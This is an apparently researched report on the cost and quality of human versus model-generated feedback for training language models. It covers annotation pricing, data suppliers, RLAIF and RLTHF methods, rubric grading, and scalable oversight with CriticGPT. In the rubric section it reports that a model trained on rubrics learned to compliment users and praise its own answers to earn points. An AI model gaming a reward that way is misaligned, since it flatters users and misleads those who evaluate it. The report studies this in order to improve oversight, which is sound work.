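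| | Crowd worker's choice | Physicist's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for labelling | $0.25 | $113.33 |
| Paid training | $0.03 | $8.50 |
| Review | $0.05 | $42.50 |
| Price with the platform's share | $0.50 | $246.50 |
| Share of labels that pass | 80% | 62% |
| Cost of one usable label | $0.62 | $398 |

Recruiters advertised the $170 rate in 2026, the platform's share is close to that of the company Mercor, and the 62% comes from the Omni-Reward dataset. The other figures are assumptions. The physicist's correction costs about 640 times as much as the crowd worker's choice. The longer task accounts for a factor of 40 and the higher pay for a factor of 11, so hourly rates alone are a poor guide to the price of feedback.

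If clearer instructions raised the physicists' pass rate from 62% to 80%, a usable correction would cost $308. The developer could therefore spend up to about $70 more on each correction to achieve that rate. High prices also weaken the case for labelling a pair more than once. At 75% agreement, taking the majority of three labels pays only if preparing a pair costs more than 2.6 times as much as a label. That threshold is $1.30 at the crowd worker's price per label and about $640 at the physicist's.

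### Minutes per label

For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, annotators took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70. If the quickest pairs were also the cheapest, that is $36 an hour for the quickest pairs and $8.40 an hour for the slowest. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. This is well below the 500,000 that Skywork gives as an upper limit for its human-verified pairs.

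Several choices kept the price low. Some of the paper's authors labelled pairs without pay. The annotators prioritised objective questions with little controversy, and language models checked many of the responses in advance. Annotators also discarded pairs when they couldn't tell which response was better. A developer who needs labels for ambiguous or specialised questions should expect to pay more.

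Skywork also gives a sample budget of $50,000, which would pay for 100,000 human labels at an assumed 50 cents each. Its alternative is to buy 50,000 human labels for $25,000, spend the other $25,000 on 500,000 model-generated labels at 5 cents each, and automatically filter several million pairs at a cent each. But the labels alone use up the budget, and the filtering would add $10,000 per million pairs.

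Image questions take longer. In the MM-RLHF project, Zhang and colleagues report an average of more than 8 minutes for each question that called for a long answer. In that time, annotators scored four responses, gave their reasons and ranked the responses. Four responses form up to six pairs, so the time per pair can be as little as 80 seconds.

Labelling time can be a small part of the total hours worked. If all 30,000 prompts in MM-RLHF had taken 8 minutes each, labelling would have required 4,000 hours. But the project employed more than 50 annotators for two months, and 50 people working full time would put in about 17,000 hours. Eight experts also checked the work and sent weak labels back. Zhang and colleagues don't report pay or hours, and many annotators may have worked part time. At $15 an hour, labour would cost about $0.50 for each of the 120,000 pairs using the lower figure and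 $2.20 using the higher one. An estimate from labelling time alone could be too low by a factor of four.

### Labels that fail the checks

In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built a test set of preference pairs covering text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Annotators wrote the criteria for comparing two responses, such as how closely a picture follows the prompt, and three people then judged each pair. The team removed 38% of the original samples: 23% because the criterion was too vague or too specific, and 15% because the annotators disagreed.

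The final set contains 3,725 pairs, which implies that the team started with about 6,000. Each surviving pair required 4.8 judgments if all three annotators judged every sample, or 3.7 if they judged only the samples with valid criteria. If writing a criterion costs as much as one judgment, removing invalid criteria before anyone judges the responses lowers the cost of a usable pair by 17%.

These discard rates aren't typical of all feedback. The annotators were three doctoral students who worked on the paper and volunteered their time, and they had to write the criteria as well as apply them. They were also building a test set, whereas a developer building a training set might keep some of the disputed pairs.

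A wrong label can also pass the checks if annotators and reviewers both overlook the error. The pass rate then stays high, and the label seems to cost less than it does. If the errors are random, 75% agreement doubles the number of labels needed, so the crowd worker's usable label effectively costs $1.24. At 65% agreement it costs $2.06. Annotators who agree 75% of the time are therefore worth up to 67% more per label than those who agree 65% of the time.

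### From crowd workers to professionals

In 2023, Sun and colleagues spent about 30 cents on each choice between image descriptions. By 2026, AI developers were also paying for professional judgment. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg, recruiters offered $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys, $170 to experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 to software engineers. Experts made up 30% of the participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work. Recruiters have a reason to advertise their highest rates, so these hourly rates don't show what the average professional earns.

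El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes a project in which Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Tampa, uses invented cases to write tasks for a model. One task is to write the developmental history of a pupil who needs an individual education plan, using interview notes, school records and a medical report. A second team reviews the model's answers, and a third adds information for training. Kozak's team has 40 contractors. She earns as much from 20 hours of this work as from 40 hours at her school job. Since three teams contribute to each example, Kozak's hours would account for only part of its cost.

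Some suppliers no longer charge by the hour. Snorkel AI, which began as a software company, now sells finished datasets and simulated environments in which models practise tasks. Its experts write the tasks and rubrics, while models do much of the quality checking. In Reuters' *Exclusive-Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand for complex AI*, chief executive Alex Ratner says this lets Snorkel pay experts more while preserving its margins. Snorkel also says its annualised revenue passed $350 million in September 2026, up from about $20 million a year earlier.

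A developer who buys annotators' hours pays for every label, including those that fail quality checks, while a supplier that sells a finished dataset bears that loss itself and has to include it in the price. The supplier therefore has a reason to reduce waste, but also to set an easy standard for passing, so the buyer still needs to check a sample independently.

### Mercor's margin and customers

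Mercor, which supplied Kozak's work, started in 2023 as a hiring company. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Information reported on one of Mercor's financial documents in July 2026, and 茄子 (2026) summarised the figures in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026 and paid about two thirds of its revenue to contractors. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, citing Bloomberg, puts the contractors' share at 60–70%.

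If a physicist earns $170 an hour and Mercor's margin is 33%, a developer pays about $254 for each hour of the physicist's work. Mercor expects its margin to reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. At the 2030 margin, the same hour would cost $386 if contractors' pay remained the only direct cost. Mercor attributes the expected increase to its growth and to changes in what it sells, so it could reach that margin by selling products that need less human labour rather than by charging more for the same work.

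Mercor's more recent figures are larger but harder to interpret. NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026) reports that in November 2026 chief executive Brendan Foody claimed $3 billion in gross annualised revenue and sales of $250 million in the latest month. The $3 billion is the monthly figure multiplied by twelve, not a year's actual revenue, and it includes the money that goes to contractors. If their share were still two thirds, about $1 billion a year would remain for staff, other costs and profit.

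About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on, so a single customer can greatly affect the company. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July, though the remaining customers more than made up for the loss. A breach at a supplier shared by several AI developers can also expose information about all of their training projects.

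Mercor forecasts that foundation-model developers will provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030. Foody says the company already has more than 100 customers, and The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that it is also seeking business from Chinese developers. Dina's *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, which designs simulated environments and which Foody had himself backed. A program can often check whether a model completed its task in such an environment, and these checks may replace some human feedback. People still have to design the tasks and decide what counts as success.

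Investors expect this market to keep growing. CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026) reports that Mercor raised $750 million in November 2026, at twice its valuation a year earlier. Forbes estimates that Surge AI, a rival that supplies human preference data, is worth about $24 billion. Surge doesn't publish accounts, so readers can't tell from its valuation what it charges developers or pays annotators.

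### Deadlines and pay disputes

Rushed work can look cheaper than it is, because its quality may suffer. In September 2025, the Guardian reported that a contract worker who rated answers from Google's models had her time limit cut from 30 to 15 minutes per task. She had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words, and the shorter limit made her doubt the quality of her work.

Halving the time per answer halves the pay, but it lowers the cost per detected error only if the annotator still finds more than half as many errors. Suppose a task pays $20 an hour and each answer contains one error. If an annotator spends 30 minutes on each answer and finds 60% of the errors, each error found costs $16.67. If the annotator spends 15 minutes and finds only 25%, the cost rises to $20. Nobody has published a test of halving the time on the same answers, so the real change in detection could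 be smaller or larger.

Pressure on the people who run a project may also affect its labels. In Gazetteer SF's *New troubles at Mercor*, former Mercor employees said that some teams worked until 2 a.m. on poorly planned projects with unrealistic deadlines, and that the company dismissed some people without paying their final bonuses. Mercor replied that it bases employment decisions on performance and business needs, and ties bonuses to individual performance.

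These employees were Mercor staff, not annotators, and their accounts include no measurements of label quality. But unclear projects and short deadlines could plausibly cause bad labels. Experienced annotators may also leave if they expect late pay or sudden changes in their hours, and the developer must then pay to train replacements. In the physicist example, if contractors left after 10 corrections instead of 40, the cost of training would rise from $8.50 to $34 per correction, and the cost of a usable correction would rise from $398 to $459.

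### Human data and computing costs

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimate that labelling cost 3.1 times as much as computing in 2024. Their labelling figure is the sum of the estimated revenues of major data-labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox. Their computing figure is the sum of the reported costs of the final training runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 2.

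The two totals cover different things. The labelling total includes the companies' work for other customers and on other models. Scale, for example, labels data for self-driving cars and the US military. Some of the data goes into testing, experiments and later models. The computing total covers only final runs, as Zhu and Kang acknowledge, and leaves out data centres and the research that precedes a run. The broader labelling total and the narrower computing total both raise the ratio of labelling to computing costs. However, the labelling total omits the developers' own annotators and smaller suppliers, which lowers the ratio.

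The result depends on how much of the revenue came from data for those six models. If the share was below 32%, labelling cost less than the final runs. Labelling also cost less than computing if experiments and failed runs brought the full computing bill to more than 3.1 times the cost of the final runs. If half the revenue came from data for those models and the full computing bill was twice the cost of the final runs, labelling cost 0.78 times as much as computing.

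Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. The 88-fold figure isn't a credible measure of how fast total spending grew. They attribute it largely to Mercor, whose annualised revenue rose from $1 million to $100 million. But Scale alone had revenue of about $870 million in 2024, so an 88-fold rise in the total would have added at least $860 million, and Mercor's growth accounts for at most $99 million of that. The figure may be an average of the companies' growth rates.

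Zhu and Kang give two examples of individual models, and both assume that a human label costs $100.

| Model | Examples | Assumed cost of labels | Computing cost | Price per label at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 | 140,000 | $14 million | $500,000 | $3.57 |
| SkyRL-SQL | 600 | $60,000 | $360 | $0.60 |

Zhu and Kang point out that labels would still cost more than computing if their estimates were ten times too high, which is true for both models at $10 a label. At Skywork's highest price of 70 cents, however, the labels for MiniMax-M1 would cost $98,000, about a fifth of the cost of computing. A price of $100 may be reasonable for some of the hard problems with verified solutions, which take more work to produce than a choice between two answers. But MiniMax did not report its labelling costs, and Zhu and Kang's figures estimate what the data would cost if people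 had labelled all of it, not what the developers spent.

The estimate shows that a developer can spend more on expert data than on a single post-training run, especially a small one, but it doesn't establish Zhu and Kang's broader claim that human data is the main marginal cost of training frontier models. Developers can also reuse the same labels to train several models, whereas they have to pay for computing each time.

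### When a correction is the better buy

In the RLHF-V experiment, about 200 corrected responses reduced the hallucination rate of the model Muffin as much as 2,200 of Sun's choices did. Sun's choices cost 30 cents each, so if this result holds elsewhere, corrections are the cheaper way to get the same reduction when they cost less than about $3.30 each, the price of 11 choices.

*RLHF Deciphered* reports that written feedback takes three times as long as a choice. If the same is true of corrections, and the annotators earn the same hourly pay, each correction costs 90 cents and 200 corrections cost $180. But if corrections also require people who earn four times as much per hour, each one costs as much as 12 choices, and the choices become slightly cheaper in total than the corrections.

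The table shows how the break-even price changes under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Break-even price of a correction |
|---|---|
| As measured | 11 choices, or $3.30 |
| 62% of corrections and 80% of choices pass the checks | 8.5 choices, or $2.56 |
| Choices between Muffin's own responses would be twice as effective | 5.5 choices, or $1.65 |
| Both of the above | 4.3 choices, or $1.28 |

The third row allows for the possibility that the corrections worked better partly because they used Muffin's own responses. Corrections that cost three times as much as choices would still be better value unless choices between Muffin's own responses were at least 3.7 times as effective as Sun's choices.

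The number 11 also depends on the dataset sizes the researchers compared. The benefit of each new label usually shrinks as a dataset grows, so a developer who already has thousands of corrections can't assume that the next one is worth 11 choices. If adding choices changes the hallucination rate only slowly, a small error in measuring that rate can change the estimated number of equivalent choices by hundreds.

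The comparison covered one model and one kind of error, so a developer who wants a more helpful or safer model can't use the same exchange rate.

At the prices above, a direct test with 2,200 choices and 200 corrections of the same model's responses would cost $840, not counting the cost of training the models and checking their outputs. A developer planning to buy tens of thousands of labels could run this test first, record how long each task takes, and use its own break-even price.

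## Dividing the labelling between people and models

Developers can also cut the cost of feedback by having models do some of the labelling. A model can replace the annotators, label everything while people recheck the doubtful cases, or apply a standard that experts write once. The savings depend on the kind of mistakes the labelling model makes, because random errors average out in training but the trained model learns consistent ones.

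### Replacing human labels

In AI feedback, a model does the annotator's job. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, had Google's language model PaLM 2 label preference pairs in four steps:

1. The model reads the instructions, the prompt and both responses, and explains which response is better.
2. It then answers "1" or "2", and the developer records the probability of each answer.
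3. The model compares the responses again in the opposite order, because models tend to favour a response for its position.
4. The developer averages the two results. If response A gets 70% when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, its label is 60%.

A reward model learns from these percentages, and reinforcement learning follows as usual. Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a label from a model cost $0.06 and one from a person cost $0.67. Human evaluators preferred the policy trained on AI feedback to the one trained on human feedback in 50% of comparisons for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. On prompts that invited harmful answers, 88% of the AI-feedback policy's responses were harmless, compared with 76% for the human-feedback policy. Combining the two kinds of label gave no improvement over human labels alone.

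However, head-to-head preferences can hide a loss of accuracy. *HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to label nine responses to each of 18,500 prompts. After training, evaluators preferred the model's responses more often than before, but the share they found satisfactory fell by 4.6 percentage points. The drop amounts to 11 of the 240 test prompts, so chance may explain part of it. But GPT-3.5 tended to favour detailed, well-presented answers over correct ones. Its labels matched human judgment on 78% of pairs for open questions, 56% for mathematics and 48% for multiple-choice questions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

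GPT-3.5's labels cost ¥0.32 per prompt, while Li and colleagues put the human price at about ¥150. The model's labels were 58.6% accurate overall. If the errors had been random, a developer would have needed about 34 times as many labels as with perfect ones, and the model would still have been far cheaper. But the errors weren't random. They favoured polished wrong answers, and more labels would have reinforced that preference.

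Comparisons from 2025 found that how well a model's labels can replace human ones depends on the task. In *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o's labels trained a summariser almost as well as human labels did, but brought no improvement on the conversations in HH. In *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which covered six classification tasks, small models trained on GPT-4o's labels were 3 to 10 percentage points less accurate than those trained on human labels. A 2026 study with newer labelling models found results more favourable to model labels.

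### Human and model labels for TikTok comments

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German comments on political parties' TikTok accounts. The task is difficult because annotators must distinguish hostility towards people from criticism of a policy. A model first removed comments that had nothing to do with immigration, which left 25,974. Six crowd workers labelled 5,000 of these. The researchers used 1,200 comments with several labels each as a test set, and 3,800 with one label each for training. GPT-5.2 labelled the whole collection.

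Hakimi and colleagues also tested active selection, in which the classifier's uncertainty determines which comments people label next. The classifier first trains on 30 labelled comments. In each of ten rounds, people label another 50 comments, those for which its predictions have the least confidence, and it trains again on all the labels so far. The researchers simulated this by revealing labels they had already collected. The table shows the average score of four classifiers on a scale of 0 to 100. Missed hostility and false alarms both lower the score.

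| Source of labels | Training labels | Cost | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, random selection | 530 | $44 | 69.1 |
| People, active selection | 530 | $44 | 70.7 |
| People, all training comments | 3,800 | $316 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5.2, the same comments | 3,800 | $4 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2, the whole collection | 24,774 | $28 | 75.0 |

For the same comments, a label from GPT-5.2 was about as useful as one from a single crowd worker. When GPT-5.2 labelled the whole collection, three of the four classifiers did better than with the human labels and the fourth did worse. The open-weight model Qwen3.5 roughly matched people, with an average of 73.5 for the whole collection.

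Active selection helped only slightly. Hakimi and colleagues conclude that none of their four selection strategies reliably beat random choice, partly because the first filter had already removed the irrelevant comments. Choosing the comments the model was least certain about did beat random choice in most comparisons, but by a small margin. With random selection, increasing the human labels from 530 to 3,800 added 4.1 points, or about 1.4 per doubling. By that rough measure, the 1.6 points from active selection matched the gain from doubling the labels. Avoiding that doubling would save $44 here, but more than $200,000 if each label cost as much as the physicist's correction in the earlier example.

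The study still needed people to label the 1,200 test comments, at a cost of about $100. Without those labels, the researchers couldn't have known which model's labels to trust.

### Sending doubtful labels to people

Active selection decides which items get a label. Xu and colleagues instead have a model label everything and use human effort to find and correct its mistakes. Their method, reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback (RLTHF), has six steps:

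1. GPT-4o labels every preference pair, using a description of the task, the user's principles and a few examples.
2. A reward model trains on these labels. For each pair, the developer calculates the margin, which is the reward of the response GPT-4o chose minus the reward of the one it rejected.
3. The developer ranks the pairs by margin and finds two sharp bends in the resulting curve. Labels above the upper bend, the "elbow", are mostly right. Labels below the lower bend, the "knee", are the least reliable.
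4. If the margin is strongly negative, the developer reverses the label without asking anyone. The cut-off mirrors the elbow, so if the elbow is at +2, the cut-off is −2.
5. People label the next pairs in the ranking, starting from that cut-off.
6. A new reward model trains on the human labels, with each one repeated several times, and on GPT-4o's labels from the safer part of the ranking. The developer repeats the process from step 2, and the final reward model labels the whole dataset.

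For example, if the elbow is at +2, the developer would keep a label with a margin of +3 and reverse one with a margin of −3, but might send one with a margin of −1.5 to a person.

Xu and colleagues tested RLTHF on HH and TL;DR. On HH, human labels for 6% of the pairs raised accuracy on unseen pairs from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. On TL;DR, human labels for 7% of the pairs raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. They then used DPO to train policies on the resulting labels. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred each policy's responses to those of the model before DPO.

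| Labels | HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% of pairs relabelled at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF, with 6–7% relabelled by people | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Random relabelling does little because people spend most of their time confirming correct labels. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, relabelling 6% of pairs at random corrects only 1.5% of the dataset. RLTHF raised accuracy on HH by 15 points, more than twice the share of pairs that people labelled, so the reward model must have extended their corrections to similar pairs. This depended on the repetition and filtering in step 6. Without them, five rounds of human labels raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the full method.

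These results support the claim that RLTHF can match full human labelling, at least on these two datasets. Xu and colleagues think it did better than full human labelling because it removed noisy labels. But people label the hardest pairs, so 6% of the labels may take more than 6% of the effort. If those pairs take three times as long, the share is closer to 18%. Xu and colleagues also used test results to decide how much data to use and when to stop, and a developer would need extra human labels to get those results.

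The 89.6% accuracy on HH is surprisingly high too. If HH's annotators mislabel a random quarter of pairs, as their agreement rate implies, no model should match more than about 75% of their labels. The labels in this test were probably more predictable than HH's original ones, so mistakes may be harder to find in ordinary data.

### How much human checking to budget

If a model mislabels 30% of items, having people check 30% seems natural. Lin and colleagues tested this rule with a method called ACT. GPT-4o labels every item, then either GPT-4o or a second model estimates the probability that each label is wrong. People relabel the items most likely to be wrong, according to these estimates, until the budget runs out.

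A budget equal to the error rate is enough only if the checker flags every error and nothing else. The table estimates the share of errors ACT found with this budget, based on the number of false alarms Lin and colleagues report. Random checking would find a share about equal to the error rate.

| Task | Error rate | Errors found when GPT-4o checked itself | Errors found by the best other model |
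|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photographs | 12% | 51% | 53% |
| Types of clothing | 22% | 51% | 53% |
| Car models | 10% | 24% | 34% |
| Emotion in tweets | 18% | 48% | 49% |
| Irony in tweets | 34% | 39% | 53% |
| Yes-or-no questions about medical scans | 30% | 57% | 60% |

Usually, about half or more of the errors remained, but the resulting data was still useful for training. When Lin and colleagues gave unchecked labels less weight where this helped, the trained models were 0.1 to 3.3 percentage points less accurate than those trained on human labels alone. Adding a 10% buffer to the checking budget nearly closed this gap on four of the six tasks and reduced it on the other two. The researchers recommend that developers measure the labelling model's error rate on a small human-labelled sample and then add a buffer.

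The right buffer also depends on how well the checker finds errors. When GPT-4o checked its own labels for irony, it found 39% of the errors, while random checking would have found 34%. A developer can detect a weak checker early by having people label a random batch alongside the batch the checker marked as suspicious. If people overturn labels equally often in both, the checker isn't helping.

ACT's tests cover only classification, where each item has one right label. A preference between two long answers may depend on several considerations, which makes it harder to judge whether its label is wrong.

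### Writing the standard once

A model can apply an expert's judgment to many responses. The simplest reusable standard is an answer key. In the improved version of their method, Li and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the correct answers to mathematics and multiple-choice questions, so it only had to check whether each response reached the right answer and compare the reasoning of those that did. Its accuracy rose from 56% to 80% in mathematics and from 48% to 82% on multiple-choice questions, while the cost per prompt rose only from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35. After a model was trained on these labels and some extra safety data, satisfaction rose by 2.1 percentage points instead of falling.

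Written instructions can also serve both people and models. Hakimi and colleagues first asked crowd workers a single question about whether a comment was hostile to immigrants, but the workers barely agreed (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.175). The researchers therefore asked whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and, if so, whether it portrayed these groups negatively. A comment counted as hostile only if both answers were yes. GPT-5.2 received the same guidelines, and the two questions raised its average agreement with people across 22 topics from 74% to 79%. The classifiers also improved by 1.8 to 5.0 points with 3,800 labels, but with the whole collection the two versions scored within about two points of each other.

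Rubrics extend this approach to open-ended answers. For OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, 262 physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria for 5,000 conversations about health. Each criterion adds or subtracts up to 10 points, and GPT-4.1 checks which criteria a response meets. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 for agreement with physicians, on a scale where guessing gives about 0.5 and perfect agreement gives 1. It scored higher than the average physician in five of seven subject areas. For PaperBench, another OpenAI test from 2025, a model graded attempts to reproduce research papers against criteria written with the papers' authors. The model scored 0.83 on a similar measure, but each rubric had taken weeks to prepare.

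Developers can also use rubric scores as rewards in training. In 2025, Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI found that this improved HealthBench scores by more than a quarter compared with training on a model's overall rating of each answer. Writing a rubric is worth the cost when it can be used to grade many responses to the same prompt. If a rubric costs $250 to write and a model grades 1,000 responses at a cent each, each grade costs 26 cents, including the rubric. However, all 1,000 grades are for a single prompt, and each new prompt needs its own rubric.

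General principles avoid this cost because they apply to any prompt. In Anthropic's 2022 work on AI feedback, a model used 16 such principles to judge which responses were less harmful. But general principles leave more to the model's interpretation, which can make its grading less consistent.

Training against a rubric rewards anything that earns points, even if it doesn't improve the answer. In 2025, researchers at Ant Group found that a model trained on rubrics had learned to begin by complimenting the user's question and to praise its own answers. They had to add a rubric that penalised both habits.

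Omissions from a rubric cause a similar problem. Suppose the rubric for the market photograph gives one point each for naming the oranges, the apron and the coat, but doesn't penalise invented objects. A description that names all three and invents a sleeping cat receives full marks. If mentioning an animal sometimes earns points on other pictures, training will encourage the model to mention one in every description. Someone therefore has to read high-scoring responses during training and revise the rubric when those responses are poor.

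### Errors that the judge and the trained model share

The main objection to sending only doubtful labels to people is that a model trained on wrong labels may repeat the mistakes in them. Suppose the labelling model mistakes every folded coat for a cat. A reward model trained on its labels learns to prefer descriptions that mention cats, so its scores agree strongly with the wrong labels. RLTHF then places these pairs above the elbow, where no one relabels them. The method finds errors that contradict the general pattern of the labels, so it misses errors that the labelling model makes consistently.

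Some of Xu and colleagues' results fit this objection. When they ran RLTHF without any human labels, five rounds of training on HH raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.7%. But in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024) first trained a reward model on human labels for 15% of a dataset, then used it to label the rest and trained it on the labels it gave with high confidence. This improved performance by an average of 7.9% and came close to the results of training on all the human labels. One explanation is that a reward model's later labels reflect what it learned first, so it matters whether the first labels came from people or from another model. However, the two studies also differ in other ways.

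In the TikTok study, several models made the same error. They labelled comments about border control hostile more often than people did, by 49 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 55 for Qwen3.5, and 45 and 63 for variants of the two models. They seem to have treated negative language near words about borders as hostility, whatever position the comment took.

Classifiers trained on model labels were also more confident when they were wrong. They assigned a probability above 90% to their wrong answer in 11–30% of errors when trained on GPT-5.2's labels and 21–39% when trained on Qwen3.5's, compared with 2–14% when trained on human labels. A moderation team that reviewed only low-confidence decisions would miss more of these errors. But the classifiers trained on model labels also had over six times as many labels, which could itself make them more confident, so the comparison doesn't isolate the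 effect of using model labels instead of human ones.

Other results count against a strong version of the objection. In one experiment by Lee and colleagues, the same model served as both the judge and the starting policy, and people still preferred the trained version's responses 66% of the time. On four of the six tasks in the ACT study, GPT-4o found nearly as many of its own errors as the best other model did. Many errors are probably slips that a model can catch when it looks again and explains its reasoning, but a model that misunderstands irony or border policy will probably misunderstand it again.

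Developers can look for shared errors by having people check a random sample of labels, including those that seem certain. RLTHF does this with fewer than 0.1% of the pairs, all from the confident region, or fewer than 100 in a dataset of 100,000. If a consistent mistake affects 0.5% of the confident pairs, 100 checks have only a 39% chance of including an example, and a single example would look like a random error.

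Sampling each topic separately is more effective. Hakimi and colleagues grouped the comments into 22 topics, and the border-control error appeared only in this breakdown because it hardly affected the overall scores. Labelling 20 comments from each topic would cost about $37 at their price. A gap of 49 points in one topic would then be more than four standard errors, though detecting smaller gaps would require larger samples.

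Lin and colleagues also tested choosing items for review at random, with each item's chance of review proportional to its estimated probability of error. In training, corrections to items that were less likely to be reviewed count for more, so the correction to an item with a 2% chance of review is multiplied by 50. On average this gives the same loss as checking everything, as long as every item has some chance of review. But the large multipliers made training unstable. The classifier for car models reached only 11.5% accuracy, compared with 86.0% when people checked the most suspicious labels. It is therefore better to correct labels by checking only the suspicious ones, and to use a separate random sample to find out what the checker misses.

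A developer can also use judges from different companies. In the ACT study, another model found 53% of GPT-4o's errors on irony, up from 39%, although Lin and colleagues identified the best checker only after testing several. Judges from different companies can still make the same error, which comparing them won't expose. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, for example, both misjudged the comments about border control. Showing the labelling models similar human-verified pairs, as Skywork did, could help with such topics, but only after people have labelled some examples correctly.

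### Demonstrations or preference pairs

A developer also has to decide what kind of labels to buy. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2026) studied how to divide a budget between demonstrations for initial fine-tuning and data for the later stage, such as preference pairs for DPO. If a demonstration costs $5 and a preference pair costs $1, a $10,000 budget divided equally between them buys 1,000 demonstrations and 5,000 pairs.

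Instead of looking for one best division, Wang and colleagues identify all those that perform nearly as well:

$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \{\, r : P(r) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,\max_{r'} P(r') \,\}$$

Here r is the share of the budget spent on demonstrations, P(r) is the model's score after both stages, and ε is the loss the developer will accept. If the best division scores 80 and ε is 10%, any division that scores at least 72 is acceptable.

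With this tolerance, the acceptable range covered 55–75% of the possible divisions on most tasks. The experiments tested models with up to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, instruction following, summarisation and helpfulness. The range was generally wider for larger models and when demonstrations cost 2, 5 or 10 times as much as preference pairs. When prices differed, spending nothing on demonstrations consistently gave worse results.

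However, a division within the 10% tolerance can still lose much of the gain from training. If the model scored 70 before training and the best division raises it to 80, a division that reaches 72 counts as nearly optimal but achieves only a fifth of the possible gain. The wide range therefore shows that final scores don't depend much on the division, but it doesn't show that developers can ignore it.

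Wang and colleagues suggest testing five ways of dividing the budget between demonstrations and preference pairs on the smallest model in a family, then using the midpoint of the acceptable range for the larger one. With a 5% tolerance, the chosen division was also acceptable for the larger model in 94% of their tests. But one trial uses the full budget for demonstrations and another uses it all for preference pairs, so a developer would have to buy twice as much data as planned to run all five. This is practical with public or model-written data, but not with expensive human labels. A smaller pilot would cost less, but results with fewer than 5,000 examples were erratic, so the method is little help to a developer who can afford only a few hundred expert demonstrations.

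## Human oversight of work that people cannot easily check

An annotator can compare two short image descriptions in a minute, but may spend an hour checking a long program or a mathematical proof and still not know whether it is right. As outputs become longer and more specialised, each judgment takes more time and is more likely to be wrong, so each correct judgment costs more even at the same hourly pay.

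If a reviewer earns $50 an hour, a one-minute check costs $0.83. If 10% of these judgments are wrong at random, a developer needs 1.6 times as many labels as with perfect ones, so the equivalent of one perfect label costs $1.30. If a check takes 50 minutes and 40% of judgments are wrong at random, the developer needs 25 times as many labels, and the equivalent cost rises to $1,042, which is 800 times as high for a check that takes 50 times as long.

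Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. Their main proposals are to have a model criticise the work, to have two models argue about it in front of a judge, or to train a strong model on the judgments of a weaker supervisor.

### Model-written critiques

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to quote parts of a model's answer and comment on what is wrong with them. Contractors first inserted subtle bugs into Python programs that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They then ranked several critiques of the altered program, and OpenAI used the rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF. The inserted bugs gave contractors a known error to look for. Without inserted bugs, contractors agreed less about which critique was better, and the resulting critic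 performed worse.

Other contractors wrote critiques by hand for comparison. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took a median of about 50 minutes per program. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. Contractors preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time for inserted bugs and 63% of the time for ChatGPT's own bugs. The comparison on ChatGPT's own bugs favoured the human critiques, because it included only bugs that a contractor had already noticed.

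CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial objections much more often than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques produced more complete critiques than contractors working alone, with fewer false alarms than CriticGPT alone. But the edited critiques were no more complete than CriticGPT's own. Contractors often deleted its comments and less often added new ones, so they mainly removed false alarms rather than finding bugs the model had missed.

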